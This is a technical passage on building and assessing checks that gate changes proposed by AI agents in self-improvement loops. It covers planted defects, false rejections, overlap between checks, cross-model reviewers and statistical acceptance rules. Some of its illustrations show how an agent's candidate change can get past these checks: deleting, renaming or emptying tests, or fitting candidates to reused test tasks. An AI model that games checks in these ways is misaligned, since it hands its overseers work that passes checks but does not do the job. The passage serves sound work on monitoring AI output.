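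If possible, the check should be written by a different agent or person from the one that made the repair. Tao and colleagues describe a bug that appears only when a function receives an empty list. An agent that overlooks this may repair the function for other lists and then test only those lists, so the repair passes although the bug remains. In their set-up, the test agent never saw the repair and the repair agent could not edit the test, but the two agents could still misread the bug report in the same way.

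A faulty version and its repair may differ in several ways besides the fault, and a check might respond to any of them. During training, Tao and colleagues therefore ran each test on up to eight other repairs, some correct and some not. They averaged the share of correct repairs that passed and the share of incorrect ones that failed. A test that accepts everything or rejects everything scores one half. Only a test that classified every repair correctly earned the full reward.

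### Planting similar defects

Developers can test whether the check also catches variants of the fault by deliberately breaking the requirement in other ways. Software engineers call this mutation testing, and the altered versions mutants. For the slow tests, developers could delete the test file, rename the test so that the test runner no longer finds it, or keep the test but empty its body. Comparing the lists of tests catches the first two mutants but misses the third, because an empty test still runs and passes. The developers then have to extend the check or accept the gap.

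Earlier versions of Ahmadi Achachlouei's harness show why a suite needs this kind of trial even when it passes all its own checks. Version 0.3 passed 15 of 15 checks with three defects, version 0.4 passed 41 of 41 with five, and version 0.6 passed 62 of 62 with one. In one case, the code that should have compared a candidate with a reference never ran the candidate, so every comparison passed. In another, the calculation left out missing or invalid answers instead of counting them as misses. AI-assisted reviews of the design found all nine defects.

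Ahmadi Achachlouei then built 16 mutants that recreate the nine defects, and the current suite rejects them all. The perfect score is unsurprising because three of the mutants had survived until the suite gained checks aimed at them. The result gives good reason to think the suite would catch the same mistakes if they returned in the same form. It does not show what share of other defects the suite would catch, so the paper calls the mutants regression evidence rather than a measure of detection power.

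Someone who has not seen the check should choose the defects used to estimate that share. Cao and colleagues had isolated model sessions write most of their environment changes without seeing the programs or the results. In Seaquest, Codex's checks missed 59 percent of the failures under these blind changes and 39 percent under nine changes the researchers wrote themselves. Even blind defects only roughly predict the catch rate on real candidates, because real faults may occur in very different proportions.

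### Counting false rejections

Running the check on harmless changes shows whether it rejects changes it should accept. In the example, the agent might rename a test to fit new code, move it to another file or split it in two. A check that compares lists of test names would reject all three. The developers could match tests by content instead, or let a person decide such cases.

An overcautious check can look as good as a careful one if neither is tested on harmless changes. Ahmadi Achachlouei scored scripted policies, simple programs that stand in for agents, on variants of a credit model with five planted faults and 14 decoys (visible but harmless differences). One policy repeated what automatic tests had already reported, and another also reported harmless differences as defects. Both found three of the five faults, but the second raised false alarms on nine decoys and the first on none.

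Asking a model for broad coverage can have the same result. When Cao and colleagues told Codex to record every kind of object and the range of every number in Seaquest, its monitors missed no failures but raised an alarm in 99.8 percent of the runs in which nothing had changed.

A few harmless changes can expose a bad check but cannot show that a check is safe. If it wrongly rejects none of *n* independent harmless changes, the upper 95 percent limit on its rate of false rejection is

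$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With 12 changes the limit is 22 percent, and lowering it to 1 percent takes 299 changes. The list should cover different kinds of harmless work, because ten ways of renaming a test are not ten independent changes.

### Tests that reject correct work

False rejections also occur in widely used benchmarks. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that models often failed to solve. It found that at least 59.4 percent had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI had picked problems that were likely to have bad tests, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. Still, the flawed problems found in the audit make up about 16 percent of the benchmark's 500 problems.

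Each SWE-bench problem comes with a reference repair. Ben Sghaier and colleagues excluded eight problems from their study because the evaluation failed even on that repair. A test that accepts the reference can still reject other correct solutions, for instance if it requires a function name that the bug report never mentions. Developers can look for this fault by running a new check on several correct solutions written by different people or models.

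*EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) applied a related safeguard to a benchmark in which agents extend web applications over ten requests. It used the runs of the five strongest models to check whether any test was impossible to pass. Each test was passed by at least one run, and for 284 of the 288 follow-up requests, a single application passed all five of the request's tests. This rules out most contradictory tests, though some tests may still reject correct work that takes an unusual form.

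A failure can also recur on every run and still come from an error in the test. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, had five coding agents write tests for 106 problems from AtCoder, a programming-contest site, and ran them on 20,375 solutions that the site had accepted. One agent's tests produced 729 failures that recurred on every run. In 125 of these the expected output was wrong, and 15 were only rounding differences. A single problem accounted for 123 of the 125, so errors in one problem's tests can cause many false rejections.

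Xie and colleagues determined the correct output by comparing eight independently written solutions that the site had accepted, and settled disagreements with slow programs that try every possibility. They also checked that each input was legal under the problem's rules, using a validator written from the problem statement alone, without reference to the failures. For 1,094 solutions that the agents' tests had flagged, every input that caused a failure was illegal. After these corrections, 906 accepted solutions, or 4.4 percent, still proved to have real bugs. The official tests had therefore missed many bugs, but relying on the agents' raw results would have meant rejecting many correct programs.

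Another problem with old tests is that a candidate may fail one that the incumbent also fails. After each follow-up request, Nukrai and colleagues reran one test from an earlier request. Of the old tests that had passed the first time, 5.2 percent no longer fully passed. Of those that had failed the first time, 71 percent still failed. Suppose 80 of 100 old tests had passed and 20 had failed. At these rates, about 17 would fail outright on the rerun, and 14 of those would be tests that had also failed the first time.

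A gate meant to block new regressions needs the incumbent's results on the same tests, because it should count a failure against the candidate only where the incumbent passes. If a model does the grading, as in *EvoWeb*, the verdict may also change even if the application stays the same. Grading the unchanged incumbent several times shows how often this happens.

### Whether the verdict predicts failures that matter

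A check can detect its defect perfectly and still be a poor reason to reject a candidate, because the defect may not affect users. *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (Xu, 2026) screened 13 checks from a deployed agent that builds interactive programs on request, to determine which should become hard gates, meaning checks that can block a release on their own.

Xu classed a build as broken if it failed the system's own model-based judge or a user reported that it did not work, and as acceptable if it passed the judge, went online and drew no complaint. For each check, Xu calculated *J*, the share of broken builds the check flagged minus the share of acceptable builds it flagged. *J* is 1 if a check flags every broken build and no acceptable ones, and 0 if it flags the same share of both. The table lists six of the checks.

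| Check | Broken builds flagged | Acceptable builds flagged | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script error | 63 of 235 | 15 of 315 | 0.22 |
| Engine metadata | 57 of 175 | 28 of 175 | 0.17 |
| Interaction smoke test | 50 of 235 | 73 of 315 | −0.02 |
| Editable schema | 174 of 175 | 175 of 175 | −0.01 |
| Blank frame A | 0 of 235 | 0 of 315 | 0 |
| Blank frame B | 0 of 235 | 0 of 315 | 0 |

Only the first two checks distinguished broken builds from acceptable ones after Xu corrected for testing 13 checks at once. Two others showed weak signs of a difference. The other nine showed no detectable difference. Three of them flagged nearly every build, three flagged both groups at similar rates, and three flagged none.

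A *J* near zero can have different causes. The editable-schema check may be right every time about the property it tests, but nearly all builds have that property, so the check cannot separate the broken ones from the rest. The blank-frame checks target a failure that users complain about, but they fail to detect it. In a separate set, the detector flagged none of the 90 builds that people had labelled as blank. It samples a sparse grid of points and reports a blank page only if all of them have nearly the same colour. A different threshold would not help much, because overall brightness hardly distinguishes blank pages from acceptable ones. Running the detector on a few known blank pages before deployment would have exposed the problem.

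Whether a check with a positive *J* should become a hard gate depends on how many candidates are bad. If 10 percent of builds are broken, Xu calculates, the script-error check would correctly flag 2.7 of every 100 builds and wrongly flag 4.3, so most of its rejections would be mistakes. In a late round of an improvement loop, where perhaps 80 percent of candidates are harmful, a check with the same rates would stop about 21 harmful candidates and one helpful one out of every 100.

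These results come from one system over a short period. Xu's labels depend partly on that system's judge, so a check that makes the same mistakes as the judge would look better than it is. The harness also recorded skipped checks as passes, which can lower the measured *J* of a check that works when it runs.

The screen is also poorly suited to rare faults. A check for a fault that occurs in one broken build out of 1,000 would most likely flag none of the 235 broken builds in Xu's sample, like the blank-frame detector. Testing both checks on planted defects can distinguish them, since a working check for a rare fault will catch the planted ones.

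## Deciding whether a new check adds anything to those already in force

A check can pass all the trials described so far and still add nothing to the gate. To find out whether it adds anything, developers have to look at the candidates that pass every other check.

### What a check is worth

The value of a new check depends on how many harmful and helpful candidates it alone stops, and on what it costs to build and run. Over *N* later candidates, it is

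$$V = N\,(b\,c\,H - g\,r\,B - k) - F$$

A share *b* of all candidates is harmful and passes every other check, and a share *g* is helpful and also passes them. The new check stops a fraction *c* of the first group (its added catch rate) and a fraction *r* of the second (its added rejection rate). *H* is the average harm from accepting a harmful candidate, and *B* is the average benefit from accepting a helpful one. The check costs *F* to build and *k* per candidate to run.

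Suppose a loop produces 100 candidate changes, 30 helpful and 70 harmful. The existing gate passes 27 of the helpful ones and 35 of the harmful ones, so 43.5 percent of the accepted candidates are helpful. The developers are considering a new check that flags 5 percent of helpful candidates and 40 percent of harmful ones, or 28 of the 70. Its value depends on how many of those 28 the existing gate lets through.

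If the check fires independently of the gate, it removes an average of 14 harmful candidates that the gate would otherwise accept. The gate then accepts an average of 25.65 helpful and 21 harmful candidates, and the helpful share rises to 55.0 percent. If the gate already stops all 28 harmful candidates that the check flags, the check removes no more harmful ones but still rejects 5 percent of the helpful ones, and the share falls to 42.3 percent. The table also includes a better case and an intermediate one. Its last column assumes a benefit of 1 unit per helpful candidate, a harm of 1 unit per harmful candidate, a loss of 50 units for building the check and no loss for running it.

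| Harmful candidates that only the new check stops | Added catch rate | Helpful share of accepted candidates | Candidates needed to recover the building cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 (no overlap) | 80% | 78.6% | 188 |
| 14 (independent) | 40% | 55.0% | 395 |
| 7 | 20% | 47.8% | 885 |
| 0 (full overlap) | 0% | 42.3% | never |

In the independent case, the check gains 14 units per 100 candidates and loses 1.35, so recovering the 50 units takes about 395 candidates, or 99 rounds at four candidates per round. Hu and Tang's loops ended after 20 rounds. Subtracting even 0.05 units per candidate for running the check would raise the number of candidates needed to about 654. The calculation assumes that the rates stay constant, but gaming would lower the added catch rate over time and drift could change both rates.

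As the top row shows, a check aimed at a fault that the gate is known to miss can do better than one that fires independently of the gate.

Whether the helpful share rises depends only on the two added rates. Before the check, the ratio of helpful to harmful candidates among those accepted is *g*/*b*. Afterwards it is

$$\frac{g\,(1-r)}{b\,(1-c)}$$

which is larger only if *c* exceeds *r*. In the example, *r* is 5 percent, so the check has to stop at least two of the 35 harmful candidates that the gate lets through.

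A higher helpful share doesn't guarantee that adding the check has positive value. Suppose the existing gate let through only three harmful candidates along with the 27 helpful ones. The independent check would stop 1.2 of the three and reject 1.35 of the 27. The helpful share would rise from 90 to 93.4 percent, but the loop would lose more than it gained unless a harmful candidate did more damage than a helpful one did good.

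A similar thing can happen when a second model reviews code. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming-contest problems and review each other's drafts. The reviewer could not run the code, and returned either the original or a revised version. Claude's drafts solved 106 problems. GPT-5.5 repaired three of the ten failures (30 percent) but broke 13 of the working solutions (12 percent), and the pass rate fell from 91.4 to 82.8 percent. It fell despite the higher repair rate because there were more than ten times as many working drafts as failures.

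Review worked well in the other direction, with Claude reviewing GPT-5.5's drafts. The drafts solved 83 problems. Claude repaired 26 of the 33 failures and broke five working solutions, which raised the pass rate from 71.6 to 89.7 percent. But the pair cost $0.44 per problem, while Claude alone solved 91.4 percent for $0.23. Before adding a reviewer to a weak component, developers should check whether they could replace it instead.

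### How false rejections accumulate

If thirty checks each wrongly reject 2 percent of helpful candidates, independently of one another, only 0.98³⁰, or about 55 percent, of those candidates pass all thirty. Developers who assess the checks one at a time may never notice this loss, because each check adds a rejection rate of just 2 percent.

Suppose each of the thirty also stops 3 percent of the harmful candidates that reach it. Each then meets the condition that *c* exceeds *r*. Adding all thirty to the gate in the example would reduce the accepted candidates from 27 helpful and 35 harmful to about 15 and 14. This is a gain of 8.7 units per 100 candidates, but each check costs 50 units to build, so the developers would need about 17,000 candidates to recover the cost.

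For thirty independent checks to keep 90 percent of helpful candidates, each may wrongly reject no more than 0.35 percent of them. Confirming a rate that low would take about 850 harmless changes without one false rejection, by the formula given earlier. It is easier to run the whole gate on the same harmless changes and count how many it rejects for any reason. If 60 independent changes all pass, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the whole gate's false rejection rate is 4.9 percent.

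Overlap between checks is useful when it is in the helpful candidates they wrongly reject. If all thirty checks wrongly rejected the same 2 percent of helpful candidates, the other 98 percent would get through. Ideally, the checks would catch different harmful candidates but wrongly reject the same helpful ones. The loss from a false rejection also depends on what replaces the rejected candidate. In a loop that picks the best of four rewrites, rejecting the best one loses only its advantage over the next best.

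### Recording which check fires on which defect

The simplest way to measure overlap is to run every check on every planted defect and record the results in a table. The fictional table below uses the coding agent from earlier sections. The agent's checks are a rerun of old tests, a comparison of the lists of tests that ran before and after, a model that reviews the code, and a token limit.

| Planted defect | Old tests | Test lists | Reviewer | Token limit |
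|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a slow test | – | stops | stops | – |
| Renames a slow test so that it no longer runs | – | stops | stops | – |
| Empties a slow test | – | – | – | – |
| Breaks an old function | stops | – | stops | – |
| Doubles token use | – | – | – | stops |

For each check, the developers count the defects that it alone stops. The token limit stops one such defect, and the other three checks each stop none that another check would miss. The developers could remove either the reviewer or both automatic checks (the old tests and the test lists) without letting more defects through, and would choose by cost and false rejections. Removing all three would let three more defects through, so after removing any one check, they have to count again before they remove another.

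A proposed check goes into the table as a new column. The empty-test row is the only one in which it could add anything.

To save time, many gates stop testing a candidate once it fails a check. Their logs then have no results from the later checks, so nobody can tell whether those would have rejected it too. Developers have to run every check on at least a sample of candidates to measure the overlap.

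The test also needs more planted defects than one might think. If the existing gate stops 14 of 20, only the other six can be used to estimate the new check's added catch rate. A check that stops none of the six could still have an added catch rate of up to 39 percent, by the same 95 percent limit as before.

### Disabling one check at a time

In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research*, Zhou (2026) measured overlap between checks in a system of AI agents that analyse X-ray observations and write the tools they need. Each new tool first goes through automatic checks, including repeated test runs and a scan for 35 phrases that often accompany invented values. A second model, from a different provider than the model that wrote the tool, then reviews the code. The pipeline commits a tool only if it passes both stages.

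Zhou planted 65 defects in the toolkit and prepared 69 control changes without planted defects. The scans stopped six defects, the tests and structural checks stopped 12, and the reviewer stopped 46 of the remaining 47. The reviewer never saw the defects that the automatic checks stopped and might have caught them too, so an automatic check may have been unnecessary even where it stopped a defect. Zhou therefore reran the benchmark with one check disabled at a time.

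| Configuration | Planted defects that reached a commit |
|---|---|
| All checks | 1 of 65 |
| Without the scan | 0 of 65 |
| Without the tools' own tests | 0 of 65 |
| Without the review | 46 of 65 |

With an automatic check disabled, the reviewer caught every defect that the check had stopped before, so neither the scan nor the tools' own tests added to the catch rate on these defects. The number of defects that got through fell from one to zero, but not because removing a check made the gate stricter, which it cannot do. The reviewer happened to reject the one defect it had approved the first time, although the code had not changed. A difference of one defect between two configurations therefore means little.

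In 386 runs of the automatic checks during the tool-writing trials, the scan rejected 52 submissions, and its false rejections were the most frequent error of any check. Zhou tolerates them because the coding agent only has to reword the text and resubmit.

The reviewer is harder to judge. It had an added catch rate of 98 percent, but it also rejected 40 of the 69 controls, or 58 percent. If accepting a defective change does as much harm as accepting a sound one does good, a check with these rates would be worth adding only if more than about 37 percent of the changes that reach it are defective. The reviewer looks better than this calculation implies because the coding agent gets five submissions, so a false rejection does not usually mean losing the tool. Most of the reviewer's objections to the controls also named real weaknesses in the tests or the code. The agent can still run out of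 submissions, and three of ten trials with one coding model ended without a tool while an objection was still open.

The choice of defects favours the reviewer. Eleven came from objections the reviewer had raised during earlier analyses, and six exploit known weaknesses of the automatic checks. A reviewer that rejects 58 percent of sound changes might also stop many defects by chance, but a model that read the reviewer's reasons found that 44 of the 46 rejections named the planted defect.

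Zhou also tried eight models as the reviewer. Each caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects and rejected between 0 and 40 of the controls. With a weaker reviewer, the scan might well have stopped a defect that the reviewer missed. A check's added catch rate therefore depends on the other checks in the gate, and developers have to measure it again when they replace one of them.

### Programs written separately can fail together

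These measurements are needed even when two checks come from different people or use different methods. The best-known evidence comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the majority output counts as correct. The method promises the greatest gain if the programs fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether they do, using 27 versions of a missile-launch program written by students at two universities who did not communicate. They ran each version on one million random inputs. The programs were very reliable individually, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

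In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and the original specification. Combining five agent programs, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 versions, of which 48 passed the entry test. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates.

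Most of the faulty versions made the same geometry mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, so the program has to find the smallest circle that contains them. Many versions instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is larger when the points form an obtuse triangle. The mistake occurred in Python, Rust and Pascal. In 81 of the 146 pairs of faulty versions written in different languages, both versions failed on exactly the same inputs.

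Voting among three versions still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131. But the vote fails when two of the three versions share a fault, and the worst groups of three failed on 419 inputs.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured the gain from such votes in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, using twelve models' solutions to 224 contest-style problems. Voting among three versions achieved 43 percent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and voting among five achieved 44 percent. When all the versions came from one model, the figure was below 30 percent. Average reliability rose modestly with five versions, from 0.88 to 0.91.

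Their method also works for checks if one counts missed defects instead of failed tests. Suppose two checks miss *F*₁ and *F*₂ of *T* planted defects. If their misses are independent, the expected number that both miss and its standard deviation are

$$E=\frac{F_1F_2}{T},\qquad \mathrm{SD}=\sqrt{\frac{F_1F_2\,(T-F_1)(T-F_2)}{T^2\,(T-1)}}$$

The formula assumes that all defects are equally hard to find. If some are hard for any check to find, two checks will share more misses than expected, even if they have nothing in common. Those defects get through just as they would if the checks missed them because they were similar.

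### Does a reviewer from another company help?

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) provides data for this calculation. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) and then planted five errors in each. Song compared reviews by Claude in a new session with reviews by GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models. In one pair of reviews, Claude missed 94 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses were independent, we would expect about 54 errors to be missed by both models. The actual number was 65, which is 3.8 standard deviations higher.

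Adding the second model still caught more errors than running the first one again. Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 85 errors, or 56.7 percent, while two reviews by Claude found 64, or 42.7 percent. Of the 94 errors that Claude's first review missed, GPT-5.4 found 29, an added catch rate of 31 percent, while a second review by Claude found only eight, or 9 percent.

The advantage may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from its being a different model. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference of 4.1 percentage points was not statistically significant. A single review by the cheapest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found fewer errors than one by Claude. Song also warns that Claude's three rounds of reviews varied widely, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors, and that the comparison uses the best round. An automatic matcher identified the errors each review had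 found by comparing its findings with Korean descriptions. This may have disadvantaged Claude, because 20 of its 30 reviews in that round were in English.

Even the better pair of reviewers would need more work before it could serve in a gate. For both models, only about three in ten findings matched a planted error. Some of the others may have been real, unplanted faults, but a gate that rejected any candidate with a finding would probably reject nearly every candidate.

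### Checks that share a wrong definition

Two checks can also be fully dependent even when their code has nothing in common. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes a project that compared two public catalogues of objects in Earth orbit. The program calculated each of seven results twice, once by counting objects in the source files with Python and once by converting the data into a graph of more than two million facts and counting with a query language. It would stop with an error if any pair of results differed. All seven pairs agreed, but three of the results were wrong.

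The largest error was in the count of objects that one catalogue listed as still in orbit and the other as gone. Both routes counted 932, while the best later estimate is 220. One catalogue gives each object a status code, and the program treated every code as "in orbit" unless it was on a list of codes that mean an object has gone. The list left out the codes for docking. When the Gemini 8 spacecraft docked with another vehicle, for example, one catalogue ended its record at the docking and the other recorded its later landing. The program counted this as a contradiction, although both catalogues were right.

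Both routes imported that list from the same file, so a code always had the same meaning in both. Two further errors came from a source file nobody had downloaded and from a data field the developers had overlooked. A third check, which validated the graph, reported 3,564 problems, equal to the sum of six of the seven counts. The totals had to match because the validation selected the same items from the same graph, but the developers took the match as confirmation.

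Rovai recommends listing everything that two checks both import. In this project, the list contained four sets of status codes and two functions for loading files, and the comparison could not test the shared codes. Each shared definition needs a check against its original source, but that is not always enough. The developers corrected the count to 261 after reading the catalogue's documentation, but 42 of those were also errors, because the developers had misread the codes for explosions and collisions. Three new checks, built to catch the first mistake, did not flag the second.

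Asking a model for an independent check did not solve the problem. Rovai showed three Claude models the faulty code and asked them to add a second way of calculating the count. Some prompts required an independent route or forbade any sharing of code, and some included the catalogue's own definitions. Of the 75 programs, 72 returned 932, including 29 of the 30 written with the definitions. Only one of the 75 would have exposed the mistake, because it stopped when it met status codes that nobody had classified. The study covers one task and models from one company, and the models could not look anything up, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

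To find out what each program counted, Rovai ran it on an artificial catalogue in which every type of case had a different number of objects (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), so that each total could come from only one combination of types. If one object has exploded, two have collided and four have docked, a count of five can only mean the exploded object and the docked ones. Developers can use the same method to compare two checks that count things, and the result does not depend on how different the code looks.

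Models may also miss the same errors when no one gives them a definition of correct behavior. Zietsman (2026) argues that a model reviewing code without a specification can only compare the code with itself and with what the model learned in training. If the model that wrote the code learned the same wrong rule, the reviewing model will confirm the mistake. Using a reviewing model from another company makes this less likely, but it cannot supply a rule that neither model has learned.

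Zietsman planted five bugs that broke the rules of specialised fields and had four reviewers examine each one five times. One bug broke the medical coding rule that a code for the external cause of an injury, such as a fall, must not be the main diagnosis. All four reviewers missed it every time. Another bug swapped the required fuel reserve times for jet and piston aircraft. Claude declared the swapped times correct in all five reviews, while Gemini found the bug every time. Tests written from the rules caught all five bugs, but this was certain to happen because their author knew where the bugs were. The experiment shows that agreement among several reviewers is no substitute for writing the rule down. It cannot show how common such gaps are, because the five bugs were chosen to support the argument.

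The remedy for an overlap depends on its cause. If two reviewers miss a rule because nobody stated it, the developers should give them the rule or write a test for it. If both know the rule but overlook difficult cases, a stronger reviewer may help more than a third of the same quality.

### When an overlapping check is worth keeping

A good reason to keep a check that adds nothing today is that one of the others may break. The blank-page detector and the comparison that never ran the candidate, both described in the previous section, had stopped nothing for some time before anyone noticed. While a check is broken in this way, another that covers the same faults has an added catch rate well above zero.

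In the example with full overlap, the new check flags 28 harmful candidates out of 100, all of which the gate already stops. Suppose the existing check that stops those 28 is silently broken for a fraction *q* of all candidates, and no other existing check would stop them. Per 100 candidates, the new check then prevents 28*q* units of harm and loses 1.35 units through false rejections, so it is worth running if *q* is above 4.8 percent. With *q* at 10 percent, it would take about 3,400 candidates to recover the 50 units needed to build the check.

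The result changes when faults are serious. If each harmful candidate does 10 units of damage instead of one, and the other check is again broken for 10 percent of candidates, the overlapping check brings a net benefit after about 188 candidates. Duplicating a check on deleted files or leaked passwords may therefore make sense even if duplicating one on code style does not. The decision is also easier for an existing check, since only its false rejections and the resources needed to run it still count.

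The two checks must not break for the same reason. If both depend on the same test runner, a change that makes the runner skip tests disables both. The two routes in the satellite project would have caught a programming slip in either route, but not a wrong list of codes. Rovai still considers redundancy worth having to catch programming slips.

Zhou's phrase scan meets these conditions fairly well. It follows fixed rules, so it gives the same verdict every time, whereas the reviewer approved a defect once and rejected it twice. The scan takes few resources to run, and a false rejection usually means changing a few words. A second model reviewer that rejected 58 percent of sound changes would be a much more wasteful safeguard.

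Developers can avoid the false rejections by running the overlapping check without letting it block candidates and comparing its results with the enforced check's. If it starts to flag candidates that the enforced check accepts, then probably either one of the checks has stopped working or the candidates have changed. This protects the loop only if someone investigates the disagreements.

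## Choosing an acceptance rule for tests that are reused

The gate still needs a rule for how much better a candidate must score before it replaces the incumbent. Most loops accept any higher score, and they reuse the same tasks in every round because new ones are expensive. Stricter rules prevent many false acceptances, but they also reject real improvements, and loops that use them do not always produce better systems.

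### Three sources of false acceptance

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of false acceptances in a self-improvement loop: picking the best of several candidates, testing many times, and proposing later candidates in response to earlier results.

Picking the highest scorer from several candidates favours those that were lucky on the test. Suppose four rewrites are as good as the incumbent. All five versions then have the same chance of getting the top score, so one of the rewrites comes first 80 percent of the time, ignoring ties.

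Repeated testing raises the chance of accepting a useless candidate by luck. If a test wrongly accepts a useless candidate 5 percent of the time, a loop that tests one useless candidate in each of 20 rounds has a 64 percent chance of accepting at least one.

When the proposer responds to earlier results, it fits the candidates to the test tasks. Suppose three of the 40 tasks involve date formats, and a rewrite with advice on dates wins because of those three. The proposer sees that the advice survived and adds more of it, although few future tasks may involve dates. An ordinary significance test assumes that nobody used the test data to design the candidate, which is no longer true.

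New tasks in every round would stop the proposer from adapting to the tasks, but the loop would still run many tests and select candidates that scored well by chance. The usual statistical corrections account for the number of tests but not for candidates proposed in response to earlier results.

### Rules that judge one comparison at a time

In the fictional example, the agent solved 24 of 40 tasks with the third rewrite and 21 with the incumbent. It solved eight tasks only with the rewrite (wins) and five only with the incumbent (losses). The simple rule, often called greedy acceptance, keeps the rewrite because 24 is more than 21.

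A paired test ignores the 27 tasks on which both files had the same result. On the other 13, as calculated earlier, two equally good files would produce a lead this large 29 percent of the time. The rewrite therefore fails a test at the usual 5 percent level, which would have required ten wins. To cover every comparison in a run, developers can divide the 5 percent by the number of comparisons (a Bonferroni correction). With four candidates in each of 20 rounds, the level falls to 0.0625 percent, and the rewrite would have to win all 13.

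Developers can also split the 40 tasks in half. The loop picks the rewrite that scores best on 20 tasks and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other 20. Luck on the first half does not carry over to the second, so this corrects for picking the best of several rewrites. However, each half gives a noisier score than all 40 tasks would, and a rewrite that makes no real difference still beats the incumbent on the second half almost half the time. From the second round on, the loop has also already used the confirming tasks to accept or reject earlier rewrites.

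#### A threshold from prior knowledge

If developers know roughly how good the proposer's candidates are, they can calculate how large a measured gain has to be. For one candidate with independent noise, Hu and Tang show that accepting it improves the system on average if its measured gain exceeds

$$-\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2}$$

where μ and s are again the mean and standard deviation of the candidates' true effects, and e is the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose μ is −2 points, e is 2 and s is 1. The threshold is then 8 points. A candidate that scores 8 points above the incumbent is 10 points above the average candidate, but only s²/(s² + e²), or one fifth, of that advantage is likely to be real. Those 2 points just make up for the average candidate's deficit. Hardly any candidate would score that high, so with such noisy tests the rule accepts almost nothing. Four times as many tasks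 would halve e and lower the threshold to 2 points.

The simple rule is the best choice only when μ is zero. In Hu and Tang's pilot runs with the smaller Qwen model on question classification, the first rewrite of the one-sentence instruction gained 5.6 points on average, and later rewrites lost 9.4. The same measured gain can therefore justify accepting a rewrite in the first round and rejecting one in the second. The threshold is set to give the best average result in a single round and does not limit how many false acceptances occur over a run. Setting it also requires good estimates of μ and s, which Hu and Tang obtained by scoring many candidates on a large separate set of tasks.

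#### PACE

ZayxShawn's PACE turns the paired test into a betting game. The gate starts with a wealth of 1 and goes through the tasks one at a time. Each win multiplies the wealth by 1.5, each loss multiplies it by 0.5, and ties leave it unchanged. The gate accepts the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the game is at best fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20. This limit holds even if the gate checks the wealth after every task, so it can stop early and save evaluations.

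The gate accepts a change after eight wins in a row, or after ten wins and one loss. In the example, eight wins and five losses leave a wealth of 0.8, so the gate rejects the rewrite unless all eight wins came first.

The fixed bet size makes small improvements hard to detect. The wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63 percent of the tasks on which the two versions differ. If they differ on 10 percent of tasks, this requires a true gain of more than 2.6 points. PACE would usually miss smaller gains even with thousands of tasks, though a smaller bet would help.

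The 5 percent limit applies to each candidate separately, so PACE could accept an average of five out of 100 useless candidates. ZayxShawn does not claim a guarantee for the whole run, or for candidates that depend on earlier results.

#### Limits on breaking solved tasks

An average can rise while the agent loses tasks it used to solve. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, therefore count a loss as at least as serious as a win. With *w* wins and *ℓ* losses, SAGE accepts an edit only if it meets three conditions:

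- *w* − *λℓ* is positive, where *λ* is at least 1.
- The share of wins is significantly higher than *λ*/(1 + *λ*), the level at which weighted wins and losses cancel out.
- The losses make up no more than a set share of the tasks that the incumbent solved.

With *λ* at 2, the example gives 8 − (2 × 5) = −2, so SAGE rejects the rewrite. The rewrite also broke five of the 21 tasks that the incumbent solved, or 24 percent.

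Some of those losses may be noise. The score had a standard deviation of 1.8 tasks across the ten reruns of the unchanged incumbent described earlier. If tasks vary independently, an identical file would fail about three of the 21 tasks that the incumbent had just solved. A limit of 10 percent would therefore reject an identical file more than half the time. Developers should rerun the incumbent before they set this limit.

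Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, calculate how much a candidate must improve on failed tasks to offset possible losses on solved ones. Suppose an agent fails 40 percent of its tasks, and the gate allows its success rates on solved tasks to change by an average of 5 points. In the worst case, those changes are all losses, and the overall success rate falls by 0.6 × 5 = 3 points. The candidate then has to improve by more than 3 / 0.4 = 7.5 points on the failed tasks, plus a margin for measurement error.

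With the same 5-point limit, this rule would reject every improvement to an agent that fails fewer than about 4.8 percent of its tasks, because the remaining failures are too few to offset the assumed loss. Measuring each candidate's actual losses avoids this problem. Cai and colleagues' rule also requires new reference data after every acceptance.

The loop in *RRSI* uses a simpler rule without a statistical guarantee. It rejects any candidate that scores below the best score so far by more than the noise tolerance. This prevents a slow decline through many small losses, but one lucky high score raises the standard for every later candidate. If a candidate's lead over the incumbent exceeds the tolerance, its extra token use must also stay below a limit that rises with the lead.

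### Limiting what the proposer learns

Researchers began limiting what a test set reveals well before language models improved their own instructions. In 2015, Dwork and colleagues introduced the reusable holdout, which answers questions about held-out data using methods such as differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single data point affects an answer much. Blum and Hardt's Ladder, published the same year, releases a new score on a competition leaderboard only when a submission is significantly better than the previous best. Competitors who submit many slight variations therefore learn little about the hidden data.

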